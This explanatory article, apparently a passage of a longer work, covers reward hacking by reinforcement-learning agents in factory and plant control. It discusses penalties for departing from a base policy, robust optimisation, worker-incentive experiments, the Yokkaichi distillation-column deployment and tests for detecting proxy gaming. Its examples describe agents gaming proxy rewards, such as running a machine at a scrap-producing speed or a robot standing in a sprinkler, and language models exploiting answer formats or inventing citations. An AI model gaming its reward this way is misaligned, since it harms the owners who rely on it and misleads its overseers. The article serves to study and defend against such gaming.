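The penalty matters once the records contain a few bad hours. Suppose the machine also ran at 120 for 1% of the time, with the rest split evenly between 60 and 80. The average past profit is then 89.70 euros an hour, and the correlation between parts and profit drops from 1 to 0.47. Without a penalty, the agent still runs at 120 all the time. With the penalty, the highest-scoring policy runs at 80 for about 94% of hours and at 120 for the other 6%, and earns 95.90 euros an hour. That is 6.20 more than past operation, while the formula guarantees only a gain of at least 3.60. But this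 agent uses the worst speed six times as often as the operators did, and it earns 5.70 euros an hour less than it would at a constant 80.

For larger problems, nobody can calculate $\chi^2$ directly. The team's algorithm estimates it during training:

1. The current agent and the base policy each run in the simulator, and the software records the states and actions they visit.
2. A second neural network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two sets of records apart. Its output gives an estimate of how much more often the agent visits a given state and action than the base policy does.
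3. The software subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward, which is larger where this ratio is larger, and PPO updates the agent on the result.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks. Three were the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had used. In their version of the insulin task, health is the true reward and cost is the proxy, the reverse of the earlier version. The fourth task trains a language model on a reward learned from human preferences, with a small reward model as the proxy and a large one standing in for the true reward. In the fifth, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes appear watered from there.

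The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions only | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
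| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The "actions only" column uses the standard penalty from language-model training, which compares the two policies' choices in each state. It also uses a different measure, the KL divergence. For the language model, comparing actions is the same as comparing states and actions, so any difference within that row comes only from the choice of measure.

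In all five tasks, agents trained on the proxy without a penalty did much worse than the base policy, while agents trained with the penalty on states and actions did better than the base policy. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the penalised agents achieved about 85% of the gain from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic task they achieved only 11%.

The insulin task shows why a penalty on actions alone can fail. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step takes nearly the same actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A machine that runs slightly too hot every hour could drift in the same way.

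These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the team used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty. A plant that could do this would not need the proxy. The formula for $\lambda$ gives a starting point, but it requires $r$, which also depends on the true reward.

The offline methods tested on the Industrial Benchmark also keep an agent close to recorded behaviour, because a learned model is unreliable outside it. The problem here is that the reward is unreliable, even if the simulator is perfect.

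### Preparing for the worst true reward

If the engineer knows only that the proxy has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward, many true rewards are possible. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the agent to make its worst return over these possible rewards as high as possible. They assume that, under past operation, the true reward has correlation $r$ with the proxy and some fixed mean and spread.

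This sounds like a game with infinitely many opponents, but the worst reward for any given policy has an exact formula. Let $p$ be the policy's average proxy reward, rescaled so that the proxy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. In units of the true reward's standard deviation, the improvement is then at least

$$r\,p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}$$

This formula differs from the earlier bound mainly in the $-p^2$ term. Raising the proxy at all requires some departure from the base policy, and the formula penalises only the departure beyond that.

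On the invented machine with 1% of past hours at 120, only two sets of hourly profits fit the assumptions. One is the real set, and in the other, speeds 60 and 80 earn about 88 and 89 euros and speed 120 earns about 224. The robust policy runs at 120 for 5.7% of hours and at 80 for the rest, and gains 6.70 euros an hour in both cases. That is a much better guarantee than 3.60, although the policy is almost the same as before.

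It also shows an odd effect of preparing for the worst. The agent runs at a ruinous speed some of the time, only to hedge against the possibility that this speed is very good, which anyone who had seen the resulting scrap would rule out.

The set of possible rewards can be too broad, so Liu and colleagues offer a second version for when the engineer knows more. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known measures with unknown, non-negative weights. This suits a plant that tracks scrap, energy and late orders but doesn't know how much weight to give lateness. After training, the algorithm also reports the weights under which the policy would perform worst, so an engineer can see which weights matter.

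The team compared both versions with Laidlaw's algorithm on the same five tasks. The new policies had better worst-case returns, as one would expect since they were trained on worst-case return. Their returns under the true reward were competitive.

A more informative test used 1,000 random sets of weights at each of several correlation levels, for the traffic and pandemic tasks. The first version had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The second version did best at some levels, but its advantage shrank when the true reward included measures that were absent from training. An engineer who forgets to list lead time as a possible goal would lose some of the protection in the same way.

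Liu and colleagues chose $r$ separately for each task, from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, by taking the value with the best worst-case return. This avoids looking at the true reward, but a higher $r$ assumes a more trustworthy proxy, so the worst cases at different values aren't really comparable. The team acknowledges that there is no principled way to choose $r$.

The other problem is actions that the base policy never took. The reward for these has no lower limit, so there can be no guarantee. In theory the penalty should keep the agent away from them, but Laidlaw's original agents still took some, because their discriminator had too little training to detect them. Training the discriminator more reduced this considerably. The evaluation left out runs that included such actions and reported separately how often this happened, so the worst-case figures describe only behaviour that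 the theory covers.

### Paying people for quantity

Economists have studied the same problem in human workers. An employer can count parts but may not be able to measure the care that goes into each one. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out to explain, among other things, why employers often pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

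In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between quantity, $e_1$, and quality, $e_2$. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of $\alpha$ per unit of quantity. The worker chooses the efforts that maximise

$$\alpha e_1 - C(e_1, e_2)$$

where $C$ is the cost of the effort to the worker. This cost is lowest at some positive level of both efforts, because people get bored doing nothing and often care about their work. With no bonus, the worker chooses that level. The crucial assumption is that more effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring. A bonus for quantity then raises $e_1$ and lowers $e_2$, even though nobody has become less conscientious.

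Suppose each unit of quantity is worth $v_1$ to the employer and each unit of quality $v_2$, and the worker gives up $k$ units of quality for each extra unit of quantity. If the worker doesn't mind uncertain pay, the best bonus is

$$\alpha = v_1 - k\,v_2$$

For example, if a unit of quantity is worth 1.50 euros, a unit of quality is worth 2 euros and $k$ is one half, the best bonus is 50 cents, a third of what the extra output is worth. If a unit of quality is worth 3 euros instead, the best bonus is zero, and the employer should pay a fixed wage even though the parts are easy to count.

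### An experiment in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tested the prediction in five firms in Fujian province that make clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The 126 workers did simple individual tasks, such as packaging. Managers recorded each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of products and did not trace defects to individuals. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and recorded who had made it.

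Each of the nine sessions lasted about three days. After a baseline period, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The target was on average 24% above normal output. The other workers received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped. In one typical session, the bonus came to about 40% of base pay.

The table compares the bonus period with the encouraging letter.

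| Usual pay | Change in output per hour | Change in defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | +16.2% | +72.4% |
| Fixed hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Piece rate | +3.7% | no significant change |

The workers on a fixed wage behaved much as the theory predicts. Those on piece rates already had a reason to work fast, so the bonus changed little. But pay type depended on the factory, so other differences between the factories could explain part of the contrast.

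The rise in defects is large in percentage terms but small in absolute terms. The average defect rate was 0.9% in the baseline period, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. The increase from 1.2% to 1.6% is about a third, not 72%, but these raw averages mix tasks with very different defect rates, which the 72% estimate corrects for. A weakness of that estimate is that about a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, so the team had to add a tiny number to every rate before taking logarithms. The team reports that the size of this number made no difference.

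Output still rose after defects were subtracted. Hong and colleagues did not study whether the firms profited, which also depends on the cost of the bonus and of a defect that reaches a customer.

The encouraging letter alone raised output by about 9% over the baseline, and the team found no significant rise in defects after adjusting for differences between workers. Defects did rise when pay depended on quantity alone.

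Other studies have found weaker effects or none, often where workers knew that someone could check quality. Hossain and List ran an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues report that *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2012) even found better work under piece rates than under a flat wage.

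In *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, John Heywood, Stanley Siebert and Xiangdong Wei varied how often work was checked. They followed 60 data-entry workers for a month and moved them from hourly pay to a piece rate with fines for mistakes. One group had a 50% chance of a check each day and the other had a 10% chance, according to *How to manage the quality quantity tradeoff*, a summary from the labour-economics institute IZA. Quantity rose, and quality could also improve with enough monitoring.

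### Where the comparison with workers fails

A learned controller doesn't tire, and maintaining quality takes it no effort. The trade-off on the invented machine comes from the machine itself. Whatever the reason for the trade-off, the result looks the same as in the factories because settings that raise output also lower quality.

But the economists' remedy of weakening the incentive doesn't work on the agent. If an employer halves the bonus, the worker drifts back towards a normal way of working, but the agent has no normal way of working to return to. Halving the reward for each part halves every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the agent still runs the invented machine at 120.

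Laidlaw's penalty for departing from the base policy acts as the effort cost $C$, and the base policy corresponds to the worker's habits. With this penalty, a weaker reward for output does keep the agent closer to past operation. Checking quality works for both the worker and the agent, but for the agent the check has to change the reward, because the mere possibility of an inspection has no effect on it.

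### Using the theory without knowing the true reward

The finite version of Skalse's theorem requires less of an engineer than the other results, because it needs only the owner's ranking of a few ways to run the plant, not a formula for the true reward. If the owner prefers speed 80 to speed 100 but the reward formula ranks 100 higher, the engineer can change the formula or remove speed 100. However, somebody has to know what happens at each setting. Nobody can list the options when there are twelve continuous settings instead of one speed, and if the agent is restricted to a range but can choose freely within it, the full theorem applies again.

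The correlation methods need an estimate of $r$, which a plant can get only from periods when it measured both the proxy and something much closer to the real goal, such as fully inspected batches. Even then, the estimate can depend on a few rare hours. On the invented machine, the 1% of hours at speed 120 lowered the correlation from 1 to 0.47. A random sample of 200 hours would miss all of those hours about 13% of the time, and the engineer would then conclude that total parts was a perfect proxy.

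Staying close to past operation also prevents an agent from discovering better settings that the plant has never tried. Where a plant has only run at speeds of 60 and 80, the agent can safely learn to run at 80 all the time, but if the best speed were 90, these methods would give it no way to find out. That loss is small for a plant that operators already run well, but a new plant has no base policy worth staying near.

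Critics often object that this kind of theory rules out every useful metric by demanding safety in the worst case. The objection is largely right about Skalse's definition, which counts a reversal between two policies even if no training run would reach either, and ignores how much harm the reversal does. Laidlaw and colleagues call the definition clearly too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues describe it as arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking.

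The theorem still shows that no metric is safe to optimise without limit over every possible policy unless it ranks policies exactly as the owner would. An engineer who can't find such a metric has to restrict what the agent may do or how far its policy may differ from how the plant already runs.

The size of the loss is more useful for choosing between metrics than a yes-or-no test for hacking. On the invented machine, pricing scrap at 5 euros, counting good parts and counting all parts are all hackable rewards. Maximising the first costs the owner nothing, the second 5.60 euros an hour and the third 90 euros an hour. Under Laidlaw's definition, with past operation at 90.50 euros an hour as the baseline, only counting all parts qualifies as reward hacking.

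## How are rewards and agents checked before they run a plant?

Theory provides few guarantees, so engineers have to test both the reward formula and the agent before the agent controls a plant. Researchers have mostly tested factory agents in simulators. One exception is a distillation column in Japan, which a reinforcement-learning agent has controlled since 2022. The companies involved have described how they prepared for this.

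### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, makes butadiene for synthetic rubber at its plant in Yokkaichi. A distillation column separates the butadiene from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Waste heat and steam both heat the column, so using more waste heat saves steam. The liquid level in the column also has to stay steady, because fluctuations can harm product quality.

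The plant's automatic controllers couldn't balance these goals as the weather changed, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. ENEOS picked the column for this reason, as it didn't want to replace controllers that already worked well, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. (Yokogawa, the control-systems company that supplied the agent, sponsored the article.)

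The agent learned with an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. A conference paper, *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018), applied it to a model of a different chemical plant. "Factorial" means that the algorithm splits up the choice of action. Five valves with ten positions each have 100,000 possible combinations, but if the algorithm can treat the valves separately, it evaluates only 50 options. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) uses a related algorithm with the same kind of split. In a commercial plant simulator, that algorithm learned a stable policy without being given the model behind the simulator.

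### From simulator to direct control

ENEOS and Yokogawa gave the agent control of the column in four stages:

1. They built a simulator of the column from plant data, and the agent trained there.
2. Engineers examined the agent's control actions, their safety and the likely energy savings. If they found the behaviour hard to explain or the savings unclear, the agent went back to training.
3. For six months, the agent proposed valve settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system.
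4. The agent then set the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic devices that block an action or shut down equipment in a dangerous state) stayed active, and operators could switch the agent off.

The first stage can expose an agent that fails to learn or can't handle a simulated disturbance, but it can't expose an error in the simulator. *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (2026), a paper on data-driven models that fit well but fail when used for optimisation, includes an example of what a process model can leave out. In its vinyl acetate process, a stream of mainly acetic acid and water flows back to the start, but the paper's simplified model returns no water. An agent trained on that model would never learn what happens when water builds up in the loop.

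The second stage relies on the engineers' judgement, but staff at Yokkaichi say in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that the agent sometimes moves the valves in ways humans would never think of. An engineer can't tell from such a movement alone whether it is a better way to run the column or a way to exploit the reward.

During the six-month third stage, the operators reviewed about 17,500 proposals if they kept to their usual pace. But they entered only the settings they accepted, so the trial tested the agent and the operators together. It couldn't show what a rejected proposal would have done, or whether the agent could have recovered from it. The companies' accounts don't give the share of proposals that the operators rejected.

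### What the results at Yokkaichi rest on

The agent first controlled the column on its own from 17 January to 21 February 2022, running for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-spec product. Operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't expected.

A 35-day test could easily miss a rare failure. If each day carried the same independent risk of off-spec product, a daily risk of up to about 8% would still be compatible with a clean record. The longer run that followed is better evidence. In a joint statement with ENEOS, Yokogawa (2023) reported that operation was stable and product quality was high over almost a year, while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. By 2026 the agent had been in use for more than four years.

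The companies also report that the agent cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. A footnote to the 2023 statement specifies the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure doesn't cover all the steam used by the plant, and perhaps not all the steam used by the column. It also doesn't show how the agent would compare with a better conventional controller. Gu and colleagues' hybrid, which combined fixed settings with an ordinary controller, did as well as the best of their agents.

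All of these figures come from the companies themselves, and there seems to be no independent evaluation. The reward formula for the column doesn't appear to be public either, so an outsider can't tell whether product quality is part of the reward or a separate limit. In Yokogawa's statement, Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute, calls the design of the reward "the key to reinforcement learning" and recommends building knowledge of process control into it, but the statement doesn't include any terms or weights. The papers on vinyl acetate don't show how ENEOS weighs steam against a steady level, because their reward is for a different process.

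The accounts also differ on whether the agent changed. According to the 2023 statement, the same control model remained in use after plant modifications during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa's case study describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Both can be true if they refer to different shutdowns. A retrained agent is a new policy, so the six months of review apply to it only as far as it behaves like the old one.

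### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia and a German alternative

Yokogawa has since installed several FKDPP agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control the unit that uses a liquid called amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. Engineer Live's *AI agency* describes a similar sequence, in which the agents trained on a detailed simulator with many kinds of disturbance and then took over the unit one section at a time. The plant's interlocks remained in place. The article doesn't mention a period when operators entered the agents' proposals by hand.

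Preliminary results show 10–15% less amine and steam use, and about 5% less power use. The savings are plausible, but the article omits the baseline, the length of the comparison and the purity of the treated gas. Purity matters because a plant can usually save steam by removing slightly less acid gas.

At Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, operators review each recommendation from the company's models before they change anything. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, the models draw on more than a million simulations run in advance. Within seconds, they recommend conditions that use little energy, with the product specification as a limit.

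In late 2024, operators of Evonik's 1-butene distillation received a dashboard based on the models, and daily steam use then fell by 6% on average. This result can't be compared directly with the one at Yokkaichi, because the columns and baselines are different.

With permanent review, an operator can stop a bad recommendation even if the fault that caused it develops years after launch. But the operator has to recognise it as bad, and someone who has accepted thousands of good recommendations probably won't check the next one carefully. Evonik is developing an automatic link from the models to the plant's controls, which would raise the same questions ENEOS faced.

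### Test cases before training

An engineer can find many faults in a reward formula before any agent trains on it. In *Test-Driven Reward Function for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaensch, Kübler and colleagues (2022) adapted the software development practice of writing a test before the code that has to pass it. According to Wegmann and colleagues, the designer improves the reward function in small steps and checks each version against test cases.

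The simplest test case is a pair of situations and a statement of which one the owner prefers. The reward formula has to give the preferred situation a higher score. Four of the invented examples from earlier would have failed such a test:

| The owner prefers | to | Reward formula | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour at speed 80 | An hour at speed 100 | One point per good part, minus one per scrapped part | 76.8 and 84.0 |
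| A part made correctly | A part spoiled and then repaired | Profit plus a 2-euro bonus per repair | 1.50 and 1.50 |
| Delivering an overdue order | Never delivering it | One point per on-time order, minus a little for electricity | Below 0 and 0 |
| Servicing a machine that will probably fail next week | Skipping the service | This week's costs | −500 and 0 |

The second test is particularly useful because it doesn't require predicting what the agent will do. A reviewer only has to notice that the formula gives a spoiled and repaired part the same score as a part that was right the first time, without foreseeing that the agent will run the machine at 120 to produce more defects.

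These tests take minutes, whereas training can take days, but they are apparently still unusual in production planning. Wegmann and colleagues searched the literature, found 357 papers and judged 12 relevant. They concluded that only the paper by Jaensch's team offered a method for designing a good reward function.

A test covers only situations that someone thought of, and a reward that passes every test can still misrank the cases in between. For example, a scrap price of 5 euros ranks the four speeds of the invented machine correctly but misjudges some mixtures of them. If both situations in a test use the same faulty sensor reading, the test will pass and the plant will still lose money.

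Some researchers want to use the owner's preferences directly. In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, Yu, Wu and Ke (2026) address the problem that one reward function must both define the goal and guide the learning. Their software compares pairs of runs by how close each comes to the best possible runs, and learns from these comparisons how to score a run. On a standard set of simulated control tasks, agents trained this way did at least as well as agents trained with handwritten rewards.

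In *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026) apply a related idea to chemical processes and derive the reward from experts' preferences. This could help where an expert can recognise good operation but can't put a price on it. The learned reward is still a proxy, so an engineer should test it with pairs of situations the experts didn't see.

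### Sweeps of the weights

A *sweep* repeats the training with different weights to find out how much the agent's behaviour depends on them. If a small change in one weight leads to very different behaviour, the engineer needs to know that weight precisely. On the invented machine, the scrap weight can be almost 25% too low before the agent moves from speed 80 to speed 100.

This margin can be misleading, because the scrap weight of 3.50 euros comes from the price of material, which also determines what the plant earns on a good part. If the price of material falls by just over 8%, both weights change and speed 100 becomes the best. Sweeping one weight at a time would therefore make the agent's choice look fairly robust when it is quite sensitive to prices. Sweeping the prices behind the weights is more useful, because prices are what change in practice.

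A sweep takes many training runs, since each set of weights usually needs several to separate the effect of the weights from luck. It also can't detect a missing measure. If the formula leaves out lead time, changing the weights for scrap and energy won't show how the agent affects lead time.

### Measures kept out of the reward

To detect a missing measure, the plant needs to track something the agent isn't rewarded for. This *held-out measure* might be the number of customer complaints, the result of a second inspection or the hours of unplanned maintenance. If the reward rises while the held-out measure gets worse, the agent may be exploiting the reward formula.

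On the invented machine whose inspection misses half the defects, raising the speed from 80 to 100 increases the measured profit but sharply cuts the true profit. The plant could detect this by periodically rechecking 200 shipped parts with a more careful method. About 1% of the parts shipped at speed 80 are defective, compared with about 4% at speed 100, so the recheck would find about two bad parts at speed 80 and about eight at speed 100. An alarm set to go off at six or more bad parts would go off by mistake in about 2% of checks at speed 80 and catch the problem in about 84% of checks at speed 100.

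The recheck works only if it doesn't share the fault of the first inspection. Measuring the same parts again with the same camera would find nothing new. Customer complaints are more independent, but they can take weeks to arrive.

A held-out measure also stops being a fair check if engineers use it to choose among many agents, as happened with the test sets in the Munich study. A plant that selects its agent by complaint rate therefore needs a different measure for the final check.

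### Evaluator Stress Tests

The checks described so far depend on someone knowing which test to write or which measure to watch. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) proposes a more automatic method, based on the premise that a real improvement should survive small changes to features unrelated to the goal. If an agent's high reward disappears when the friction in its simulator changes slightly, the agent was probably exploiting the simulator.

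The test makes two kinds of change and compares how far the score falls. Write $\Delta_e$ for the fall after a change to something the agent might be exploiting, and $\Delta_c$ for the fall after a change to something that matters for the task. The test calculates

$$G = \frac{\Delta_e}{\Delta_e + \Delta_c}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and flags the agent when $G$ is above a threshold. For the language models in the study, the best threshold was 0.6.

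An engineer could run the same test on the hypothetical powder dryer, in which a soft sensor estimates moisture from the exhaust air temperature. Suppose the agent scores 100 points in a simulator. The engineer first swaps in a soft sensor that uses other readings, keeping the powder as dry as before, and the score falls to 70. She then restores the old sensor and makes the powder wetter, and the score falls only to 90. $G$ is $30/(30+10)$, or 0.75, so the test flags the agent. If the agent were really drying the powder, the second change should lower its score more than the first.

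The formula is meant to give a value between 0 and 1, but this fails if the second change raises the score. In one of the paper's examples, $\Delta_e = 0.31$ and $\Delta_c = -0.12$, so $G$ is about 1.6. That still exceeds the threshold, but if $\Delta_c$ had been −0.40, a clearer case of the same problem, $G$ would have been negative and the test would have missed it.

In the main results for reinforcement learning, the method detected 81.7% of hacking episodes (its recall), and 78.4% of its alarms were right (its precision). These results come from 2,156 expert-labelled episodes in games, simulated robots and test worlds, none of which involved a factory.

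These numbers are probably weak evidence about the stress test itself, because an earlier version of the work, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reported the same two percentages for a group of six detectors. The 2026 paper describes these detectors in an appendix, and none of them makes the two changes and compares the results. Two of them compare the proxy reward with the true reward, which a plant usually can't measure.

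In the language-model experiments, the stress test alone caught 76% of cases in which a model had exploited the format of its answers, but only 11–18% of cases in which the exploit didn't depend on format, such as invented citations. A second detector, which checked whether the automatic score still agreed with human ratings, caught 67–71% of the cases that didn't depend on format. In a factory, the stress test would likewise miss an exploit that still works after every change the engineer tries, for example because all the available soft sensors have the same error.

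False alarms would also be a bigger problem in a plant. Experts had labelled 21.3% of the episodes as hacking. Given that share and the published rates, about 6% of the clean episodes must have set off a false alarm. If only 2% of a plant's runs involved hacking and the detectors worked equally well there, about four in five alarms would be false.

The second detector is close to a held-out measure, but it uses correlation, which can mislead. Suppose the agent on the invented machine gets one point per good part and always runs at speed 100. Hours with fewer defects produce more good parts and more profit, so reward and profit are perfectly correlated, even though the plant would earn more at speed 80. An engineer should therefore watch the level of the held-out measure as well as its correlation with the reward.

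### Comparison with the existing controller

To find out whether profit is lower than it could be, a plant needs to know what the old controller would have earned under the same conditions. The reported savings at Evonik seem to come from a before-and-after comparison, and those at Yokkaichi may too, although the year of data there at least covers every season. Luo and colleagues got a fairer comparison by alternating their cooling agent with the old controller from day to day.

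Alternating between the agent and the old controller works well for measuring energy use, which responds within hours, but poorly for measuring wear. If the agent damages a pump on Monday, the old controller runs the damaged pump on Tuesday, and both appear to need the same amount of maintenance. To compare wear, a plant has to give each controller its own machine or leave each in charge for the whole interval between two overhauls.

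### Slow damage inside the limits

An interlock trips when a reading crosses a threshold. It can stop a reactor from overheating, whatever the agent has learned, but it won't trip if the agent slowly makes things worse while every reading stays within range.

Suppose the scrap rate on the invented machine drifts from 2% to 3% at speed 80, still under a limit of 5%. That costs the plant 4 euros an hour. In one hour, the expected number of defects rises from 1.6 to 2.4, which nobody would notice among the random variation. Over a week of continuous running, it rises from about 269 to 403, while chance alone would normally move the total by only about 16. Engineers can detect such drifts with a *cumulative sum chart*, which keeps a running total of the differences from the normal level. Random differences mostly cancel in that total, so a small persistent one becomes visible as it adds up.

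A count of off-spec product can hide a decline in quality in the same way. Suppose a column's product must be at least 99.5% pure and the operators used to average 99.8%. An agent rewarded for saving steam has an incentive to run closer to the limit, since extra purity generally takes more heat. If it averages 99.6% without ever going below 99.5%, the plant will report no off-spec product and a good energy saving. The owner may be pleased, because customers weren't paying for the extra purity, or may find out later that one of them depended on it. The published results for Yokkaichi report no off-spec product in the 35-day test but don't give the purity before and after, so quality may have stayed the same or declined slightly.

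Wear takes even longer to show. One adjustment every 15 minutes comes to about 35,000 a year, while an agent that moved a valve every minute would make more than 500,000, all within the permitted range. Someone could spot this on the first day by comparing the number and size of the movements in the control system's logs with the operators' record. But technicians would find out whether the extra movement had done any harm only when they opened the valve at a scheduled shutdown. The column at Yokkaichi has been through regular shutdowns since 2022 and, according to an ENEOS manager quoted by Control Global, has had no problems related to the model. That is reassuring about wear, but it would be more so if ENEOS published what its technicians found in the two valves.
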